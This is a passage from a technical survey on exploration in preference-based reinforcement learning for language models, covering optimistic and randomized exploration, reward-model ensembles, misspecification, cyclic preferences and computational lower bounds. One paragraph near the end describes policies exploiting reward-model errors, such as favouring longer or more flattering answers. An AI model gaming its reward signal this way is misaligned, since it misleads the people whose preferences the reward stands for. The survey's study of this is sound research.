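| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
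| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, inverse tanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

None of the three earlier methods clearly beats DPO on both models. XPO leads DPO by 1.3 points on Mistral but trails it by 0.7 on Llama, while SELM trails DPO on Mistral and leads it on Llama. Each GEB variant beats DPO on both, but the best variant differs between models, and Li and colleagues chose among three. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama, the −π variant scores 28.27, DPO scores 25.72, and the inverse-tanh variant, which did best on the held-out prompts, scores 24.90. The inverse-tanh variant leads on MATH-500, with 71.0 against DPO's 67.6. Each MATH-500 score has a standard error of about 2 points because the test has only 500 mathematics problems.

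The experiments with other divergences agree better with the theory. The uncalibrated bonus, which should pull the policy towards the reference, lowered the win rate relative to DPO by 1.2 to 3.6 points in three of four settings and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth.

Evidence that GEB broadens exploration is modest. Models trained with GEB produce more responses that are improbable under the reference policy. But the share of distinct two-word sequences, a common measure of diversity, is 0.2700 for DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 for the GEB variants. Only the −π variant, which has the best AlpacaEval score, is slightly below DPO.

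*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) keeps the explicit confidence set. Its method collects each comparison by pairing the previous policy with an uncertainty-seeking enhancer like that of Xiong and colleagues. The main policy then maximises its improvement over the previous policy under the least favourable reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum. For linear rewards the regret is of order d√T/γ, up to logarithmic factors. The practical version still maintains the design matrix, and Jia reports better results than existing preference-optimisation methods on five benchmarks.

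## Randomized exploration and learned uncertainty

The optimistic guarantees so far assume that the learner can find the policy with the highest optimistic value, but this search can take an impractical amount of computation. Randomized methods instead draw one plausible reward at random and find the best policy for it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For neural networks, a collection of reward models can replace the random draw, and disagreement among the models measures uncertainty.

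### Why maximising optimism can be intractable

The search is hardest when a response has many steps. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. After H steps, the states and actions form a trajectory τ. An annotator compares two whole trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to their feature difference, φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂). Text generation fits this description if the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token.

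If φ(τ) is a sum of per-step features, the reward is also a sum over steps. For any fixed θ, dynamic programming can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and recording the best action in each state, since that action does not depend on how the learner reached the state. The bonus ρ‖μ(π) − μ(ν)‖_{V⁻¹}, where ν is the comparison partner, does not allow this because it is the norm of a total, not a sum over steps.

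A small example shows how hard the search becomes. In a graph with n nodes, the policy labels node i with +1 or −1 at step i of an n-step trajectory τ. Each edge gives one entry of the feature vector φ(τ), equal to the label at one end minus the label at the other. This entry is ±2 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so the squared length of φ(τ) is four times the number of edges whose ends have different labels.

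Before any comparisons, V = λI and we can take the estimate θ̂ to be zero. If the partner labels nodes at random, its average features are also zero. The optimistic policy is then the labelling that separates the most edges. Finding that labelling is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In a triangle, for example, the label −1 at the last node separates two edges if the first two labels are both +1, but none if both are −1. The best last action therefore depends on earlier actions, although the state (the step number) is the same.

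Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a more general result by Efroni and colleagues that maximising such bonuses is intractable even with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out good approximations in particular problems.

### Optimistic guarantees for trajectories

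With unlimited computation, optimism works as well for trajectories as for single responses. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows the reward to be any linear function of trajectory features, even one that is not a sum of per-step rewards. The learner keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, given the uncertainty in the reward estimate. It then compares the pair of remaining policies whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty width.

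When the transition probabilities are known, the regret is of order d√T/γ up to logarithmic factors, as in the linear theorem, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Pacchiano and colleagues also handle the mismatch between expected and sampled feature differences that arose in repairing COPO's proof. They show that, with high probability, a design matrix built from expected differences is at most twice the one built from sampled trajectories, plus a multiple of the identity that grows only logarithmically with T.

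When the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, their theorem gives regret of order

d√T/γ + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) · S√(AdT),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The abstract states a much smaller bound. With S = 100 and A = d = H = 10, the abstract's bound is about 742√T, whereas the last two terms of the theorem alone add up to about 41,600√T.

The algorithm is a statistical benchmark more than a practical method. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, and the learner has to search over pairs of them. In the graph example, the most uncertain pair consists of a maximum cut and the same labelling with every sign reversed, so applying this rule also requires solving max-cut.

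### Drawing a plausible reward

Thompson sampling replaces the search with a random draw. In each round, the learner fits θ̂ to the comparisons and draws

θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance ρ²V⁻¹.

The learner then finds the policy with the highest average reward under the drawn reward vector θ̃. Because θ̃ is a single vector, dynamic programming works again if the features add up over steps. The draws vary most in directions that the comparisons have measured least, so the learner sometimes overrates an uncertain policy and tries it. Suppose a policy's estimated reward is 1 below that of the only alternative, and the draws of this difference have a standard deviation of 1. The learner then tries the policy in about 16% of rounds. If the estimate is correct, further comparisons narrow the distribution and the learner stops trying the policy.

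The regret proof for optimism requires the learner's value estimate to be at least the true best value in every round. A random draw satisfies this only some of the time, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, building on work by Abeille and Lazaric, show that a constant probability is enough. Let

f(θ) = max over π of ⟨θ, μ(π) − μ(ν)⟩

be the best possible improvement over the partner ν under θ. As a maximum of linear functions, f is convex. Rescale the confidence ellipsoid to a unit ball, and let θ̄ be a point on its surface where f is largest. The slope of f at θ̄ points straight outwards, since otherwise a move along the surface would increase f. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so f is at least f(θ̄) everywhere beyond the flat plane that touches the ball at θ̄.

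After rescaling, the draw is a standard normal vector. It lies beyond this plane when one normal variable exceeds 1, which has probability 15.9% in any number of dimensions. The proof uses a looser lower bound of 8.6%. If the confidence set contains θ⋆, every draw beyond the plane is optimistic, meaning that f(θ̃) is at least f(θ⋆).

The remaining step bounds the loss when the draw is not optimistic. Let w be the uncertainty width of μ(π) − μ(ν) for the policy π that a random draw produces, and let p be the probability of an optimistic draw. Nearly all draws lie within cρ of θ̂, where c is of order √d up to logarithmic factors. Two such draws can differ by at most 2cρw in the value they give to π's improvement over the partner. Therefore

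f(θ⋆) − f(θ̃) ≤ 2cρ · E[w | optimistic draw] ≤ (2cρ/p) · E[w].

The last inequality holds because w is never negative, so the optimistic draws contribute at most the full E[w]. E[w] is the expected width of the comparison the learner is about to make, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds its sum over rounds. Adding the ordinary estimation error, which is at most (1 + c)ρw, completes the bound on the gap.

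Randomized exploration has a looser guarantee than optimism. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, c is about 18, so the gap is at most about 250ρ times the expected width, compared with 2ρ times under optimism. Most of the difference comes from c, because a normal vector in d dimensions typically has length √d, so most draws lie well outside the confidence set.

The argument also requires the learner to fix its partner before the draw, because f is not convex if ν changes with θ̃. Using the previous round's policy as the partner satisfies this condition.

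### Two randomized algorithms

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) applies the idea to linear MDPs, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. Because the learner doesn't know the transitions, it adds Gaussian noise to its estimates of future value as well as to the reward vector. This noise could produce unrealistically high values in poorly explored states, so the algorithm replaces the estimate there with the largest possible future reward. Each round requires a logistic regression and a pass of value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, and the running time is polynomial in d, H and the number of actions.

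The learner requests a preference only if two independent draws of the reward vector, θ₀ and θ₁, disagree enough about the pair:

E|⟨θ₀ − θ₁, φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)⟩| > ε.

If the draws are normal, the left side equals 2/√π ≈ 1.13 times the standard deviation of the predicted reward difference under one draw. The rule therefore sets a threshold on the uncertainty width, as Ji, He and Gu's active-query algorithm does. But the learner can estimate the left side by averaging over random reward models, so the rule also works for models without a design matrix.

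With g = √(1/γ + B²), Wu and Sun prove regret of order

εT√d + d³H^(5/2)g√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)g³

and a number of queries of order d⁴g⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. If ε = T^(−b) for b up to 1/2, the regret grows like T^(1−b) and the queries like T^(2b). Ignoring all other factors, 10,000 rounds could combine regret of 100 with 10,000 queries, or regret of 1,000 with 100 queries. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off in its dependence on T. Ji and colleagues avoided it by assuming a minimum gap between the best response and every worse one.

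Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. With d = H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, 1/γ is about 22,000. If the unstated constants are 1, the last term of the regret bound alone exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 10¹⁹.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the dependence on d by using an existing reinforcement learning algorithm for planning. Their theory assumes this algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy for any reward vector, in any MDP. Their learner draws a reward, obtains a policy for it and compares one trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy.

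| Method | Transitions | Leading regret term | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Known | d√T/γ | Search over pairs of policies |
| Wu and Sun | Linear, learned | d³H^(5/2)√((1/γ + B²)T) | Logistic regression and value iteration |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Any | √(d³T/γ) | Logistic regression and one reinforcement learning run |

The d³ and d^(3/2) bounds are not directly comparable, because the regret in the last row excludes the experience the reinforcement learning algorithm needs. The smaller dependence on γ comes from a tighter confidence set, which an optimistic learner could also use. None of these analyses includes a KL penalty.

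A variant draws θ̃ around zero instead of around θ̂, so the learner chooses policies for their uncertainty and ignores their estimated reward. Its regret can grow linearly with T, but at the end it returns a single policy that is optimal for the average of its reward estimates and has a suboptimality gap of order √(d³/(γT)).

### Selecting comparisons in batches

Asking an annotator for one answer per round is slow, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also propose a batched version. The learner collects unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling each pair once would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by 1 + C, for a chosen constant C. It then selects pairs, with repeats allowed, by greedy D-optimal design, each time adding the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant is as large as labelling every collected pair once would have made it, or when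 it has selected as many pairs as it collected. Annotators can label the whole selection in parallel.

The number of batches grows only logarithmically with T. For d = 10, λ = 4, C = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, the method behind the bound gives about 100 batches. The proof assumes that greedy selection always increases the determinant at least as much as labelling everything would. The standard guarantee for greedy selection ensures only 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible increase in the log-determinant. Under this weaker guarantee, the number of batches rises to about 160 and the regret bound grows by a constant factor. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues requires on the order of T queries for √T regret in the worst case, so no theorem ensures that the learner will need fewer labels.

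In the experiment, a simulated cart balances a pole, and the simulator's built-in reward supplies the preferences. Over ten runs, all versions perform about as well as training on the true reward, and the version with optimal design uses the fewest labels. Even the version that collects a label for every pair uses at most 150 preferences, while ordinary training uses the true reward 4.9 million times. This saves feedback but not computation, since each of the 30 rounds includes 30 steps of policy training.

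### Ensembles as a substitute for the confidence set

A neural reward model has no exact formula for the distribution of plausible rewards. For general reward classes, Wu and Sun analyse a version of Thompson sampling that draws rewards from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of rewards given a prior and the data. Its guarantee applies to regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior, not to every individual problem. The main difficulty is computing the posterior, and they suggest approximating it by bootstrapping, which trains several models on different random resamples of the data.

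An epistemic neural network generalises this idea. Besides the prompt and response, it takes an extra input Z, called the epistemic index, and each value of Z produces a different plausible reward. If these rewards agree, the estimated uncertainty about the response's reward is low. In the simplest case, Z selects one member of an ensemble of separately initialised networks.

Ensemble members can give similar outputs even on unfamiliar inputs, so their agreement doesn't always mean that the data support the prediction. Randomized prior functions address this by adding a network with random, frozen weights to each trainable member. Training adjusts the trainable part to cancel the random part where there is data, while the random parts keep the members' outputs different elsewhere. The frozen network in Lobel and colleagues' coin-flipping method has a similar purpose.

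In a linear example, such an ensemble shows less uncertainty than the confidence ellipsoid. Each member k has a random prior vector θ_k with independent standard normal entries, and its trainable part is fitted to shared numerical labels by least squares with penalty λ. The member's final parameter vector is then θ̂ + λV⁻¹θ_k. With λ = 1 and m comparisons along one direction, the members' standard deviation is 1/(1 + m), whereas the uncertainty width is 1/√(1 + m). After 100 comparisons, the standard deviation is about ten times too small. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each member's labels would make the two equal. Without that noise, the ensemble still ranks such directions correctly by how often annotators have compared them, which may be enough for choosing the next pair.

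### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest saving from this approach. Its experiments train a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 varied prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulates the annotators. The simulator chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model from their rewards, so the Bradley–Terry assumption holds by construction. The same simulator judges the final models by comparing their answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of the starting model, so the evaluation cannot show whether people would prefer the same answers.

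The experiment compares four ways of using the labels:

- Offline RLHF takes all its responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model and trains the policy once.
- Periodic RLHF collects new responses every 400 batches of 64 prompts and retrains both models from scratch on all the data so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. It generates 16 responses per prompt and has a random two of them compared.
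- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but uses an ensemble to choose which two responses to compare.

The ensemble has 100 members, each a small trainable network plus a frozen random one, on top of the reward model's shared layers. Every member predicts the probability that one response wins for each of the 120 pairs among the 16 responses. The learner requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

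This rule accounts for the noise in an answer as well as the uncertainty in the reward. If half the members predict a win probability of 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the variance is 0.16 and the answer carries about half a bit of information about which half is right. If all members predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the rule doesn't select the pair again, because the members already agree that the two responses are equally good. If half the members predict a reward difference of 6 and half predict 10, the variance is only about 0.0000015, because both halves predict an almost certain win. The two halves' reward differences are 4 apart in this case and 4.4 apart in the first, so a rule based only on the width of the reward uncertainty would rate the two pairs about equally.

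One prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Before training, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral."

The rule is a form of experimental design and adds no optimism to the policy's objective. Asghari and colleagues train the policy on the ordinary reward estimate, and all 16 candidates come from the current policy. If that policy almost never produces a good response, the ensemble can almost never select one, so the method can still fail as greedy sampling does in Xie and colleagues' example. Asghari and colleagues give no regret bound for the method.

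In experiments, information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold reductions on narrower sets of prompts. Information-directed exploration needs more computation per label because it generates 32 responses for each one, half of them for extra policy training.

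The tenfold figure reflects online learning as well as exploration, because the offline baseline lacks both. Online RLHF depends on what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The policy update raises or lowers a response's probability according to its predicted win probability minus 1/2, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to that signal. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapses unless the learning rate is lower, which also reduces performance.

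Comparing online RLHF with the information-directed version isolates the effect of exploration. The two differ mainly in how they choose pairs, although the latter also uses a slightly deeper network to compute the reward, a change that did not help the other methods. The information-directed version has higher win rates in the plots, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains. They do not state how many labels exploration saves relative to online RLHF, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration and how much from online learning.

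The 1,000-fold saving in the abstract is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each method. Extending both curves, they predict that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The offline figure is 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

Under this formula, the saving grows like n^(r−1), where r is the ratio of the exploring method's exponent b to the offline method's. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, r must be about 2.2. If r were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If offline RLHF levelled off below the exploring method's win rate, no number of offline labels would match it, and the saving would have no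 finite value.

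## Which assumptions hold for neural language models

The √T regret theorem assumes a reward that is exactly linear in fixed, known features. It also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner finds the best optimistic policy after every comparison. Training a language model violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations only add a term to the regret bound, while others make the bound larger than the worst possible regret at any realistic dataset size.

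### Features that move during training

The design matrix sums outer products of feature vectors from every round, so a response's features must stay the same across rounds. A frozen language model with a trainable linear reward head meets this condition, and *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several reward models that train only small heads on a pretrained model's embeddings. Full fine-tuning also updates the earlier layers, which changes the features.

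Suppose annotators have made 100 comparisons whose feature difference was (1, 0), and λ = 1. Training then rotates that difference to (0.8, 0.6), and a new pair has difference (1, 0). The old design matrix gives the new pair an uncertainty width of 0.10, as if annotators had already compared it 100 times. Recomputing the matrix with the updated features gives a width of 0.61. A learner that kept the old matrix would therefore be less likely to explore this pair.

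Recomputing all past features after each update corrects the widths, but the elliptical potential lemma no longer applies, because it requires a matrix that only grows. In the worst case, with two features and λ = 4, each update could move all the earlier differences onto one axis and a new difference of length 2 onto the other. Every squared width would then be 1, and the sum after 10,000 rounds would be 10,000. With fixed features, the lemma limits this sum to about 34. Real training is unlikely to behave this badly, but the regret proof does not rule it out.

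One line of theory avoids the problem by assuming an extremely wide network. Near its initial weights, a network's output is approximately linear in the weights, and its gradient at initialisation acts as a fixed feature vector. In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the data, so the approximation is more accurate. Researchers call this setting the neural tangent kernel regime. All layers train, but the features in the analysis stay fixed, with one for each weight.

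Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply this theory to comparisons. Their learner pairs the response that has the highest predicted reward with an optimistically chosen opponent. Apart from a term that depends on the size of the reward function, the regret is of order d̃√T/γ, where d̃ is an effective dimension:

d̃ = log det(I + (γ/λ)H′).

H′ is the sum of the scaled outer products of gradient differences for all candidate pairs in all rounds, including pairs that annotators never compare. The regret bound is sublinear only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

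For a network with L layers of width m, the linear approximation after t comparisons has an error of at most order

m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L³ · (t/λ)^(4/3).

The analysis keeps this error at order 1/T. With L and λ fixed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires the width m to exceed T¹⁴. An error of order 1/√T would still give √T regret, but it requires m to exceed T¹¹. For T = 100 comparisons, these widths are 10²⁸ and 10²², while the hidden state in COPO's experiments has 4,096 entries. The proof needs these widths, but real networks may be close to linear at much smaller ones.

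In their experiments, Verma and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and recompute the gradient features at the current weights, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. On synthetic nonlinear rewards with five inputs, their method has much lower regret than linear learners, whose regret grows linearly because they cannot represent the reward.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, cite some evidence that language models stay in this nearly linear regime during post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. If so, the linear theory would apply approximately even to full fine-tuning, but the features would be gradients with respect to billions of weights, and the guarantee would depend on their effective dimension. If the features change substantially, the bounds based on the eluder dimension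 still apply, but that dimension can be enormous.

### A reward that is only approximately linear

Even with frozen features, the true reward is unlikely to be exactly linear in them. Let ε be the largest error that the best linear reward makes on any prompt and response. A small ε can still matter, because *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, 2019) proves that good features ensure efficient learning only if their error is below certain hard thresholds.

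A bandit example shows why. Each of N responses has a feature vector with random entries of ±1/√d. One response has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. If θ equals the good response's feature vector, the linear reward is 1 for that response and close to 0 for the others, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. With d = 4,096, N can be about 28,000 if ε is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if ε is 0.2. All the poor responses have the same reward, so trying one gives no information about which response is good, and the learner has to try them one by one. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) summarises the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where getting within order ε of the best policy can take an exponential number of trajectories.

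*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that efficient learning becomes possible again with a less demanding target. A short calculation suggests a target of order ε√d. If the design matrix is a weighted average, any set of feature vectors has sampling weights that keep the squared width of every response at or below d. Errors of size ε in the sampled rewards can then shift the estimate for any response by at most ε√d, even with unlimited data. A learner that accepts this loss in every round has extra regret of order εT√d.

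The KL penalty changes the calculation, because small errors then have a quadratic cost. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study an optimistic learner that observes numerical rewards between 0 and 1. They state a regret of order

(d_E log(NT/δ) + Tε²)/β,

where d_E is the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate rewards. The first term is the logarithmic regret of the exact case and the second is the cost of misspecification.

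The proof appears to lose a factor of d_E in the second term. The confidence set must allow a total squared error of at least Tε² to keep the best approximate reward inside it, and a larger set has larger widths. However, the proof bounds the sum of squared widths by a constant times d_E, without a factor for the size of the set. Suppose there is only one response, its reward is unknown but between 0 and 1, and the set allows a total squared error of 100. Over 10,000 rounds, the squared widths sum to about 560, but d_E is only about 4.6, and the ratio between them grows with the size of the set. Restoring the factor gives a misspecification term of order d_E · Tε²/β, which matches the loss from an estimation error of ε√d, since that loss is quadratic in the error.

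The table gives the extra loss per round for ε = 0.01, without constants and with d in place of d_E.

| Setting | 10 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, ε√d | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.02, as stated, ε²/β | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.02, factor restored, dε²/β | 0.05 | 20 |

A loss of 20 per round is meaningless when the gap cannot exceed 2. To keep this term at 0.1 with 4,096 features, the linear reward would have to be accurate to within 0.0007 on every possible response. Reward-model training only reduces the average error on the responses in its dataset, which is a much weaker condition. The learner also needs to know ε to set its bonus. If ε is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and selecting among them, but they leave comparison feedback to future work.

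### Too many features for the data

Without constants, logarithms and the factor 1/γ, the regret bound is d√T. If the largest possible loss per round is 1, this improves on the trivial bound T only when T exceeds d². With 4,096 features, that takes about 16.8 million comparisons. UltraFeedback, the dataset in COPO's experiments, has about 60,000 prompts. At one comparison per prompt, d√T is about 1 million, or 17 times the trivial bound. With that many comparisons, the bound would improve on T only if there were fewer than 245 features.

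The usual reply is that fewer than 4,096 directions matter. If most feature differences lie close to a few directions, a few comparisons are enough to estimate the reward along them, and the other directions contribute little to the reward. In the regret proof, d enters through the log-determinant D = log(det V_T/det λI), so D can replace d and its logarithmic factor. The table gives D for 60,000 comparisons with λ = 4 and feature differences of length 2, under three assumptions about how the squared lengths divide among the 4,096 directions.

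| Share of the i-th direction | D |
|---|---|
| Equal for all directions | 11,300 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 580 |
| Halves with each direction | 84 |

With T = 60,000, D√T is below T only if D is less than about 245, which is true only in the last case. The constants and 1/γ further increase the number of comparisons needed. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, even for the halving spectrum, the full regret bound falls below the regret of not training at all only after about 6 million comparisons.

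An optimistic learner may also make the spectrum less favourable. It chooses pairs that differ in poorly measured directions, so its comparisons spread more evenly across directions than ordinary model outputs would. A spectrum measured on ordinary outputs could therefore underestimate D. Verma and colleagues' effective dimension avoids this problem because it is computed from all candidate pairs, whether or not the learner selects them.

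### Preferences that no single reward explains

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single reward scale explains all preferences. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Each preference would imply a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, but the three differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, however much data is collected.

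Such cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of annotators with strong preferences. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A randomly drawn annotator then prefers A to B about two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A.

Pooling also distorts the strength of preferences. If half the annotators give A a reward 4 higher than B and the other half give it a reward 1 lower, A wins 62.5% of comparisons. The fitted reward difference is 0.51, although the average difference is 1.5. This happens because the sigmoid flattens at large reward differences, so strong preferences change the win rate less than proportionally.

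Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, allow cycles by replacing the reward vector with a matrix Θ:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(φ(x,y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x,y₂)), where Θᵀ = −Θ.

The condition on Θ makes the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. With one-hot features, a matrix with entries of 0 and ±0.41 reproduces the 60% cycle exactly. The linear Bradley–Terry model is a special case if every feature vector includes the same constant entry. Lee and colleagues also allow other functions in place of the sigmoid.

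With cyclic preferences there may be no best response, so the target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once both incur the penalty for complexity or departure from a reference. A policy's gap is the amount by which its penalised win rate against its strongest opponent falls short of 1/2. Lee and colleagues show that this gap is at most quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, a class that includes the KL divergence. Greedy sampling then has regret of order

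min{d⁴ log²T/(βC_min), d²√(T/C_min)},

up to logarithmic factors, where C_min depends on how well the available responses cover the feature space. Unlike the earlier greedy guarantees for general preferences, this one has no factor exponential in 1/β. It still requires fixed, known features, and its dependence on dimension is worse. With 4,096 features and C_min = 1, d²√T stays above T until about 3 × 10¹⁴ comparisons.

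A random mix of annotators satisfies the theorem's assumptions if the pooled probabilities have the bilinear form and the mix stays the same. But the equilibrium may serve some annotators badly. If 60% of them always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the equilibrium without a penalty always produces A.

### When a model supplies the labels

A language-model judge or reward model can satisfy the assumptions better than people do. It can apply the same criteria in every round, and if it draws its answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, that assumption holds exactly. The experiments with COPO and information-directed exploration both use models in place of annotators. The regret guarantee then applies to the model's reward, r̃, and the shortfall under people's true reward r⋆ satisfies

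J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (gap of π̂ under r̃) + E_π⋆[r⋆ − r̃] + E_π̂[r̃ − r⋆].

Exploration reduces only the first term. The other two are the undervaluation and overvaluation familiar from offline RLHF, but here they are errors of the labelling model. New comparisons come from the same model, so they only reduce the learner's uncertainty about a mistaken reward.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies exploit such errors. These errors include a preference for longer or more flattering answers. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the score from the reward model used for training diverged from the score of a stronger "gold" model as training progressed. An exploration bonus could make the problem worse by moving the policy towards unusual responses, where the labelling model may be less accurate.

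To counter this, Hahami and colleagues propose pessimism about the reward model. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, they replace it with μ − s²/(2β). For s = 0.1, this subtracts 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 0.02. The formula can overcorrect when the distribution is not normal. Suppose half of an ensemble's members predict a reward of 0.9 and half predict 0.7. At β = 0.02, the normal formula gives 0.55, which is lower than any member's prediction, while their exact formula gives 0.71.

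This kind of pessimism is compatible with optimistic exploration because the two address different uncertainties. An exploration bonus makes sense for uncertainty about what the labelling model prefers, since more of its labels reduce that uncertainty. Pessimism addresses uncertainty about whether people agree with the labelling model, which only human judgements or other outside evidence can resolve.

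### Finding the optimistic policy

The regret proof assumes that the learner maximises the optimistic objective exactly. If the policy in round t falls short of the maximum by ξ_t, the bound on that round's gap grows by ξ_t, and the regret bound grows by the sum of these errors. A constant error of 0.01 adds 100 to the regret bound over 10,000 rounds and makes the bound linear in T. To keep the √T rate, the average error must fall at least as fast as 1/√T.

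The reward fit also has to become more accurate over time. If the total loss at θ̂ exceeds the minimum by s, the confidence radius grows by at most √(2s/γ). With B = 1 and an average excess of 0.001 per comparison, this can add up to about 14 to the radius after 10,000 comparisons and 138 after a million. The radius then grows like √T, so the regret bound is again linear in T. These conditions are difficult to check for a language model because gradient descent provides no measure of how far its solution is from the best one.

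Foster and colleagues study how much computation a learner needs to explore when it can discover responses only by sampling them. They count sampled responses separately from labels. C⋆ is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's. It measures how hard it is to find good responses by sampling from the reference policy, and it is at most e^(R_max/β), where R_max is the reward range.

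XPO needs few labels even when C⋆ is large, but Foster and colleagues prove that computation can still depend on it. Their example hides one good response among Y possible ones. Unless the learner collects at least Y/8 labels, it needs on the order of

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C⋆}

samples. This bound holds even if the learner can sample from the optimal policy for any linear reward. Such a policy rarely produces the good response unless its reward vector points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search over directions, which takes exponentially long in d, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears.

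This lower bound is small at language-model settings. With d = 4,096 and β = 0.02, its first term is about 2.3. For this d, the bound is largest at β = 1/16, where it is about 3,000. The bound is exponential in 1/β only when d is at least about 1/β³, which is 125,000 at β = 0.02. So although the theorem shows that good features alone do not ensure efficient computation, it does not show that exploration with 4,096 features is intractable.

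The SpannerSampling algorithm matches the dependence on C⋆ with two phases. In the first, it draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests rewards only for those whose uncertainty width exceeds a threshold. The potential lemma limits the number of such pairs, so extra sampling improves coverage while the number of labels stays within a fixed limit. In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward and samples from a reweighted reference policy. When the feature difference between a response and a reference response is still too uncertain, it sets the estimated reward difference to zero, which keeps the policy from favouring responses whose rewards are poorly estimated.

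For R_max = 1 and a target gap of ε′, the number of labels is of order d²/(β · min{ε′, β}), up to logarithmic factors. With β = ε′ = 0.02 and constants set to 1, this is 250,000 labels for d = 10 features and 42 billion for d = 4,096. The number of samples grows as C⋆/β² times the square of the number of labels. Generating each answer from the final policy also takes many draws from the reference policy. If C⋆ is 1,000 and the second phase has 10,000 rounds, the algorithm as written draws about 2.5 million responses just to estimate the normalising constant for one answer.

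Putting a bonus in the training loss would avoid this overhead at deployment, but Foster and colleagues prove a limit on that approach too. No algorithm that explores only with policies of the reweighted linear form and returns one of them can, in general, be both data-efficient and polynomial-time, even when its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C⋆ and e^(R_max/β). This is a worst-case result, so a modified DPO loss may still work well on particular problems.

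Exploring token by token can reduce the dependence on C⋆. If the best policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely as the reference policy does, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can depend on the token-level ratio instead if a token-by-token model of the assumed linear form can represent the best policy.

### A few large batches

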